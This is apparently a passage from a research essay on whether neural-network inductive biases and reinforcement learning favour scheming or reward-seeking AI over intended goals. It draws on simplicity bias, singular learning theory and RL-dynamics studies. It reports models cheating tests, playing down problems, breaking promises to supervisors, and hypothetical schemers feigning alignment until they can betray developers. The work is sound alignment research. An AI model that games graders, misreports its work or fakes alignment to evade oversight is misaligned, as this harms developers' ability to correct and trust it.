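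The difference also mattered after training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them with equal probability does no better than chance, as in the parody about addition. When the correct function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 did well and those with a spread of 8 did much worse. Both did badly when it was complex. Larger networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits also made more errors as the spread or the number of layers grew.

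The value of $r$ affects counting arguments in a way that is easy to get backwards. A weak preference for simplicity hurts an argument that rests on one very simple misaligned goal, but it helps an argument that rests on the number of misaligned goals. In the earlier example, $2^{45}$ misaligned goals of 80 bits competed with one aligned goal of 40 bits. The odds in favour of misalignment are $2^{45-40r}$:

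| Strength of the preference, $r$ | Misaligned to aligned |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.65 | about 500,000 to 1 |

On a universal machine, a set like this would nearly always contain a much simpler goal. With a fixed-format network, the set may not contain one, so the number of goals could itself matter. Developers avoid starting values that make networks generalise badly, which is a reason to expect $r$ near 1 in practice. Mingard and colleagues couldn't raise the preference for simple functions much above its usual level.

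### The preference depends on the parts

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Neural Redshift* which parts of a network produce the preference for simple functions. They gave random networks the two coordinates of each point on a grid and treated each network's outputs as a greyscale picture. A picture with gradual shading counted as simple and one like television static as complex. They measured complexity by how rapidly the shading varied and by how well the picture compressed, and the measures largely agreed.

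Networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, produced simple pictures at any depth and with any size of weights. With tanh or sine units, the pictures became much more complex as the network got deeper or the weights got larger. Adding more units to each layer made no difference. Connections that let a signal skip a layer and steps that rescale the signal inside the network, both standard in modern language models, tended to make the pictures simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as language models also do, tended to make the pictures more complex.

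Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slow and fast variations. With random weights, it produced pictures that looked like static. Gradient descent could train it, but it was almost useless on new inputs.

For a test closer to real systems, they gave GPT-2 random parameters and used it to generate 100 tokens from a single starting token. Over 1,000 such sequences, the output was fairly repetitive on average, although one might expect random parameters to produce random text. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation functions with ReLUs made the text even simpler, while using tanh or sine made it more complex.

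So "simple" here means simple for a particular kind of network, which can be very different from having a short program. For example, a very short program can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. But changing any one bit changes the answer, and Teney and colleagues note that such functions are hard for standard networks. A short program for a misaligned goal is therefore weak evidence that networks favour that goal, until someone shows that they represent it easily.

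### Belrose's challenge

The mathematics for a counting argument about very wide random networks was already available when Belrose challenged Hubinger to make one. If the layers are wide enough, a random network's outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in several variables, and the network is called a Gaussian process. The network's structure determines how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated, and these correlations determine the probability of every pattern of answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probabilities calculated this way closely matched those for networks of ordinary width.

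The limit also helps explain the preference for simple functions. In a wide ReLU network without constant terms, the outputs for two unrelated inputs (vectors at right angles) have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. If the sign of the output is read as a yes or no, a random network gives both inputs the same answer 60 percent of the time with one hidden layer and 71 percent with three. Similar inputs get the same answer even more often, so functions whose answers keep changing from one input to the next are rare.

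A counting argument about scheming might begin with a random network whose positive outputs mean good behaviour and whose negative outputs mean betrayal. If its outputs in a training situation and in a real opportunity to betray have correlation $\rho$, the chance that they have opposite signs is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is 14 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 4.5 percent for 0.99. On this calculation, the more an opportunity looks like training, the less likely a random network is to treat it differently.

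The sketch supports Hubinger's warning that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. The correlation depends on how similar the raw inputs are, so an untrained network treats two messages that differ in one word as almost identical, even if that word reveals that the developers have lost control. A trained model can learn to give that word great weight, but in the simplest wide limit the internal features never change. Mingard and colleagues say that the understanding of how networks learn features is still in its early stages, even for wide networks.

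Belrose suggested simulating training with a related theory, the neural tangent kernel, and adding corrections for finite width. An argument against scheming from these correlations would have the same difficulty, because it would also leave out the learned features.

### Volume in place of program length

Sampling can't find anything as rare as a trained language model. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, instead asks how much room there is around a solution that training has found. Suppose a setting of the parameters gives the lowest possible loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. For small $\varepsilon$, apart from constants and logarithms,

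$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly as we demand more accuracy.

Two networks with two parameters each, $u$ and $v$, show how this works. Both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

- In the first network, the extra loss is $u^2 + v^2$, so both parameters matter. The settings within $\varepsilon$ of the best form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is 1.
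- In the second, the extra loss is $u^2$, so $v$ can take any value. The settings form a strip of area $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2.

The strip is about 1,300 times as large as the disc when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and about 1.3 million times as large when $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion. The free parameter works like padding in a program of limited length. If all $N$ parameters of a network matter independently, $\lambda$ is $N/2$.

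$\lambda$ acts as a description length for a learner that starts from a prior over parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule. After $n$ examples, the learner can distinguish parameter settings whose average losses differ by roughly $1/n$. The settings near a solution that it can't rule out have a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, so specifying the solution takes about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits. If two solutions have the same loss but $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 12$, specifying them after a million examples takes about 199 and 239 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the odds in favour of the first are $n^2$, or a trillion to one.

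These odds change with more data even if neither solution ever makes a mistake. After a thousand examples they are only a million to one. Under the universal prior, two goals that fit the data equally well keep the same odds for ever, but in parameter space each solution has neighbours that fit slightly less well, and more data rule those out. If an AI with the intended goal and a schemer behaved identically, ordinary training data would still gradually favour whichever had the smaller $\lambda$, and nobody knows which one that is.

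*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* doubts that the theory explains why networks generalise at all. The objection has some force, because the formula shows what follows from a small $\lambda$ but not which behaviours have a small $\lambda$ in a given network.

### From volume back to programs

The learning coefficient and program length turn out to have a definite relationship, though again only in one direction. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove it by writing a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program uses coin flips to choose a region of parameter space, and then uses further flips to produce data as a network in that region would. It keeps cutting the region into smaller pieces as it goes. The rounding error at step $t$ is at most $1/t^2$, and all these errors together change any probability by a factor of at most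 about 5.2. Since this program is one of those that contribute to the universal prior,

$$-\ln M(\text{data}) \le n L_n + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + c,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss of the best network on the data and $m$ is a whole number that describes the shape of the region around it. The constant includes the length of the program.

If a network with a small $\lambda$ predicts some data well, that data must therefore be fairly probable under the universal prior. The reverse needn't hold, because the prior also contains every other program. A rule with a very short program can have a large $\lambda$ in a network that represents it awkwardly. The result also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source, and a sudden opportunity to betray would violate that assumption.

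Bushnaq removed that last assumption in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), written at a company that studies the inner workings of networks. Take any network setting $w$ and find the share of the prior's volume whose predictions stay within $\varepsilon$ of those of $w$ on every possible input. If that share is $2^{-C}$, a Bayesian learner's total error on $n$ examples exceeds that of $w$ by at most

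$$C + n\varepsilon \text{ bits}.$$

Here $C$ takes the place of program length in Solomonoff's theorem. If $C$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the excess after a million examples is at most 1,001 bits. Like Solomonoff's theorem, this bound limits the total and not any single error.

Measuring volume over all inputs suits an argument about goals, because a schemer and an aligned AI behave differently only outside training. But Bushnaq leaves open how this volume behaves in real networks, and whether a network's prior is close to that of a universal machine with limited time and memory. He guesses that the machine could imitate the network with little overhead. The converse, that the network could imitate the machine with little overhead, is probably false for networks in general, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials. It might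 hold for language models that write out their reasoning, because they can imitate such a machine, but he ran into problems when he tried to prove it.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) places programs in a continuous space. It lets a machine misread each entry of its program with some probability, so an ordinary program becomes one point among many noisy ones. The shape of the loss around that point depends on which reading errors change the output. If an entry never affects the output, the loss stays flat as that entry varies. The loss is flatter around programs that correct their own errors, which lowers the upper bound on their learning coefficient.

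Two programs can therefore compute the same function and still have different volumes around them, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other. This complicates any count of behaviours. An AI that acts well because it has the intended goal could have a different volume around it from one that acts well after working out that it should, even if both gave the same answers everywhere. Murfet and Troiani's worked examples are tiny, though, such as a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A.

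### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a real network's trained parameters where its predictions stay nearly the same. They started at the trained parameters, moved in a random direction, and recorded how far they could go before the predictions changed by more than a small set amount. They used many such distances to estimate the region's volume under the distribution of starting values. Random directions tend to miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so they also sampled more often in directions where they expected the predictions to change slowly.

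For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of drawing equivalent parameters at random is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1.2 billion bits. Yet a file listing all 31 million parameters at 32 bits each describes the model completely in about 1 billion bits. If the estimate is right, the model is far less probable than its description length suggests, which a one-sided bound allows. The estimated probability may be much too low. Reordering the units gives more copies of the same model elsewhere in parameter space, but counting them would hardly change the exponent.

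Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained two networks of 3.4 million parameters to classify photographs, and also rewarded one of them for wrong answers on a separate set. This "poisoned" network had the larger volume for roughly the first 30,000 steps, but the smaller volume by the end of training. The final difference appeared even when they measured volume using only ordinary training photographs, on which both networks did well.

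This is some evidence that networks that behave well in training and badly elsewhere occupy less volume in parameter space. But the poisoned network had to learn wrong answers for many unrelated photographs, which probably takes far more information than a schemer's single long-term goal. The measurements also fit a learning coefficient of $\lambda = N/2$, as if every parameter mattered, whereas other researchers' estimates are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their choice of measure hides the flat directions. They hope volume estimates can eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tried it.

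### Small functions and goals

These results cover tables of 128 answers, pictures, ways of sorting photographs, short strings of text and the neighbourhoods of particular trained networks, but none of them measures a goal.

The closest case is another experiment by Teney and colleagues, in which two rules fit the same training data. They showed networks handwritten digits next to a band of colour, and the correct answer rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. They varied the networks' preference for simplicity by multiplying the signal that entered each unit, and after training they tested each rule separately. With a small multiplier, tanh and sine networks learned the colour rule, the simpler one, more easily. They did best on the digits with a medium multiplier and got worse at them again with a large one. So a choice that developers make before training can change which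 of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. These networks don't plan, so the result doesn't show that the same choice would decide between two long-term goals.

A direct test would have to compare the volumes around trained AIs that pursue known goals, some intended and some not. It would have to detect a factor of about a thousand, which is the ten-bit advantage in the smaller of Hubinger's two examples. Scherlis and Belrose say that the basic version of their method usually underestimates volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, and they don't know how much of that error their improved version removes.

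## Check whether training keeps that preference

Results about random networks predict what developers will get only if training picks among the networks that fit the data roughly as a random draw would. Developers instead use gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the parameters and changes it in small steps, so it could favour functions that random draws rarely produce.

Let $P_B(f \mid S)$ be the Bayesian probability that a random network computes the function $f$, given that it fits the training data $S$. Let $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ be the probability that stochastic gradient descent, run until it makes no errors on $S$, ends at $f$. If the two probabilities are close, a count of parameter settings weighted by the starting distribution is a good guide to which functions trained networks compute. If they differ, training adds a bias that the count leaves out.

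### Gradient descent as a random draw

Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the direction of the step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) works out when this noise would turn training into Bayesian sampling. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every parameter setting, and developers would have to set it to a particular strength. A long run would then visit each parameter setting with a frequency proportional to $e^{-C}$, where $C$ is that setting's total error on the training data plus a penalty that represents the prior. Real noise may not be this uniform, and a real run may end long before its results stop depending on where it started.

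Mingard and some of the researchers who had sampled random networks tested the match directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}$ by repeatedly training standard networks from fresh starting values and counting how often each function came up. Sampling random parameters until some fit the training set would have taken far too long, so they estimated $P_B$ using Gaussian processes, which approximate wide networks. The two probabilities correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both. They concluded that gradient descent behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and isn't the main source of a network's inductive bias. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser.

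Those smaller differences could matter, because when probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude, two estimates can correlate closely and still disagree by a factor of a thousand on a particular function. A factor of a thousand is about ten bits, which is the schemers' entire advantage in Hubinger's smaller example. The result therefore supports a counting argument with a margin of thousands of bits much better than one with a margin of ten.

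### Why training misses the bad networks nearby

Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built networks that generalise badly, which shows that gradient descent isn't forced into good solutions. Their paper *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) plots the path of one training run that passed among these bad networks and ended at one that generalised well.

*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already proposed an explanation based on volume. Every solution has a basin, the region of parameter space from which training leads to it, and solutions that generalise well tend to have much larger basins than those that don't. On this account, the choice of optimiser explains only small differences among good solutions, not the gap between a network that scores 95 percent and one that does no better than chance.

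Small differences in width make huge differences in volume because parameter space has so many dimensions. If one basin is 1 percent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as large, or about $10^{4{,}321}$. If good solutions had the wider basins, training would practically never find a bad one, even with trillions of bad solutions for every good one. So counting solutions fails for the same reason as counting functions, but counting parameter settings still works.

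In 2025 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a weaker preference for simple functions in random networks went with worse learning of simple rules, which fits this picture. The poisoned network that Scherlis and Belrose trained complicates it, because that network lost its advantage in volume only late in training. Which kind of network has more volume can therefore depend on when developers stop training.

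### Where the path matters

Two training runs that start alike can produce different models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs that began with the same small language model and used the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The runs differed only in their random seed and in the wording of the request for a reward, with half using one wording and half another. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China, and one said its own drafts deserved full marks.

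This variety doesn't by itself refute the Bayesian picture, because random draws from a posterior would differ too. Refuting it would require showing that outcomes occur with frequencies that don't match the posterior. Zhong's set-up is also unusual because the reward changes along with the model, so training has no fixed target. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked at training history more systematically. Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores the result, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Brown and Young studied agents trained on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 environments unlike any in training. Salient features drove how the agents generalised. Salience depends on the particular learner and could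 differ a good deal from program length, as the parity example showed for standard networks.

Reinforcement learning departs from Bayes' rule most plainly when a model never tries something. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a well-rewarded behaviour however rare it was initially. But if a model would try a certain trick once in $10^{12}$ attempts and training makes a billion attempts, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the trick never comes up, in which case training can't reinforce it. Every successful model behaves well in training, so a schemer's good behaviour there isn't rare, but the reasoning behind it could be.

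### The prior after pretraining

In pretraining, a present-day language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or agent, partly by reinforcement learning. Since post-training starts from the pretrained model $M$, the prior that matters for the final goals is a prior over changes to $M$.

That changes the count. Nearly all random parameter settings give a network that can't form a sentence, but a modest change to $M$ usually leaves a fluent model that contains a lot of information about the world. We now need to know what share of these modest changes would lead to each goal.

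Starting from a model $M$ alters description lengths even more, because the relevant length is then $K(x \mid M)$, the length of a program for a machine that already has the model. A prompt gives a rough idea of how short this can be. Specifying 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most about 332 bits, and only about 60 if $M$ predicts the wording well enough to encode each token in 3 bits. Twenty tokens are enough to ask for either an honest assistant or one that fakes honesty until it can seize the gold. As in Carlsmith's comparison of pointers, the difference between two goals may be only tens of bits.

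At that scale the choice of reference machine matters, and here the pretrained model largely serves as the reference machine. It was trained on human writing, so it has short codes for the characters people write about, such as honest helpers, flatterers, employees who game their targets, and robots that plot against their makers. A desire to maximise hydrogen would have a longer code, and so would most of the long-term goals that make the schemers' count so large. Those goals still add to the total, but only in proportion to how readily $M$ would adopt them. The comparison is limited because training changes parameters instead of adding a prompt, and a goal that is easy to prompt may be hard to train in.

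The changes that training makes can be quite compact. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a "rank-1" part of the change recovers over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-1 change to a table of parameters is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000, that takes 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the 99 percent measures performance, and a plan to betray the developers later would add nothing to performance.

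### When the reward is indifferent

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers drift away from those of the pretrained model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that $M$ gives the answer $y$, and $R(y)$ is the reward, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes up for a disadvantage of 14 bits. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had before.

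Without the penalty, training can change the relative odds of equally good answers. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows rich-get-richer effects, in which training exaggerates the model's existing tendencies, even those that don't affect the reward. For example, say a model solves a task by method A 10 percent of the time, by method B 5 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning raises each option's score at a rate equal to the option's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. A is twice as likely as B, so its score rises twice as fast.

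| | Before training | After penalised training | After unpenalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 66% | 95% |
| Method B | 5% | 33% | 4% |
| Failure | 85% | 1% | 1% |

Odds of 2 to 1 have become more than 20 to 1, although nothing in the reward favoured A. If the same happens with goals as with methods, whichever goal has a small advantage in the pretrained model could have a large one in the finished AI. The odds of 32 to 1 in the earlier example would grow if the pretrained model was more likely to produce schemers, but the intended goal would gain if it was more likely to produce honest assistants.

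### Why varied training could favour seeking reward

Some aims earn reward on almost every task. Researchers call an AI a reward-seeker if it tries to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores it, will score highly. Such an AI can do well at programming, medical questions and writing. Its aim takes few bits to specify if the model already understands how graders work, and it doesn't need a separate aim for each task.

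If each kind of task needs its own 20-bit habit, a thousand kinds need 20,000 bits, and a single 50-bit aim of pleasing the grader is far shorter. With only two kinds of task, the habits take 40 bits and are shorter than the aim. This is the same contrast as between a rule and a lookup table, with environments in place of addition problems.

*Physics of RL* studies a mathematical toy model in which enough variety in training eventually makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however low its prior probability. On a log-log plot, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line, so the variety required grows roughly as a power of the prior odds against it. If the power were one, an aim that started ten bits behind would need about a thousand times as much variety as one that started level. An aim that started a thousand bits behind would need $2^{1000}$ times as much, so variety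 can make up for a small disadvantage but not a huge one.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they report checking it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a million training steps cover 10 environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100,000 steps of practice. If they cover 10,000 environments, it gets 100. A strategy that works everywhere gets the full million in both cases.

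However, "do what the developers intend" is also a short aim that works across environments, so variety favours it over local habits just as it favours reward-seeking. The two aims differ on tasks where the reward is wrong, such as a programming task with a faulty test that can be passed only by cheating. If each such task doubled the odds in favour of reward-seeking, 20 of them would cancel a 20-bit advantage for the intended aim.

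### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

An AI that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about the grader. They used four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

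1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
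3. They gave both copies ordinary tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed taste, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour. The opposing authority is included because a model that reads only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it, and follow it for the users' sake. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Testing three features of style with six pairs of authorities in two directions required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint.

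The tendency to side with the grader over each of its three rivals rose, on average, from the early to the late checkpoints across 14 coding evaluations. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations.

The task about promises also allowed a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. Højmark and colleagues trained copies to believe either that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

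| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

They tested the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although the user-pleasing model scored as slightly favouring the grader in three of four evaluations. The method also detected a change in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another.

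This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning on a large commercial model can strengthen a simple, widely useful aim that its developers didn't intend. It isn't evidence for scheming in particular, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that want approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that cares about gold coins would also side with the grader, as long as it thought the grader could still affect its future.

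The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was presumably much lighter than o3's, so both results can be right.

### Selection multiplied by a prior

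In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that a motivation gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it, which they call its fitness. Fitness alone doesn't determine which motivation the AI ends up with, because several motivations may be equally fit and training doesn't optimise behaviour perfectly. They therefore combine fitness with a prior, much as in Bayesian inference, and treat the AI's motivation as a draw from the resulting distribution instead of assuming it is the fittest one.

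In their basic model, three kinds of motivation have the highest fitness. Reward-seekers and similar AIs want reward or influence over how the deployed AI behaves. Schemers want something further off, such as paperclips, and need that influence to get it. The third kind is a mix of narrower motives that together happen to earn the maximum reward. If the reward has flaws, the intended motivation isn't one of the three, because an AI that cheats where cheating is rewarded will score higher.

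Counting arguments are about the prior. Many long-term goals lead to scheming, so a count favours schemers over reward-seekers. But a reward-seeker doesn't have to reason from a goal like making paperclips to good behaviour, so a preference for speed in the prior favours it over a schemer, and favours quick habits even more. A schemer that only pursues reward in training might also lose its original goal through disuse. The intended motivation may start with high probability because developers describe it to the model at length and human writing is full of people who have it.

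The count is better used here than in Carlsmith's strict argument, because it no longer has to predict the outcome alone and bears only on motivations that training leaves about equally fit. But it is one of several factors, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't put numbers on any of them. Schemers may also lose some fitness by holding back on safety research or by mistaking a test for a real opportunity. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model also leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations and revises them.

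### Intended aims or reward-seeking?

The strongest direct support for optimism comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They used realistic situations from fields including health, science and education. The improvement carried over to other tests, with gains on over 80 percent of more than 50 benchmarks. A learner that picked at random among all the policies that fit the training examples would not show this improvement. In the CoinRun experiment, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough to change what the network pursued. Together, these results suggest that a fairly small amount of well-chosen data can greatly change how a model generalises.

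Mallen and Shlegeris add that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some ways of cheating that would have earned reward. Such models stay close to the habits of the pretrained model. A sceptic about counting arguments could argue that we should expect this if a system's starting point matters more than the number of goals it could have had.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes the more worried view. Current models write the expected answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. Redwood Research considers this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of an AI that wants to do well in training and evaluation. For example, when a user asked the late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number and a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even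 ones, the model answered 4.

The benchmarks don't show which of these views is right, since a reward-seeker would do well on a test of honesty whenever it believed a grader was rewarding honesty. The same researchers' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) warns that training against misbehaviour may therefore change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward. The o3 result doesn't show how much reward-seeking would remain after safety training, because OpenAI hadn't yet given those checkpoints any.

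Both sets of results count more strongly against the idea that training produces an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader, which is among the most prominent things in reinforcement learning, and the models at OpenAI moved towards the traits that their trainers rewarded. An AI that wanted paperclips could have produced either result by playing along, so neither result rules out such a goal. Developers can test for the difference by credibly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. An AI that wants reward for its own sake will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it would lose the influence it is waiting for if it accepted. An AI with the intended goal also has a reason to refuse.
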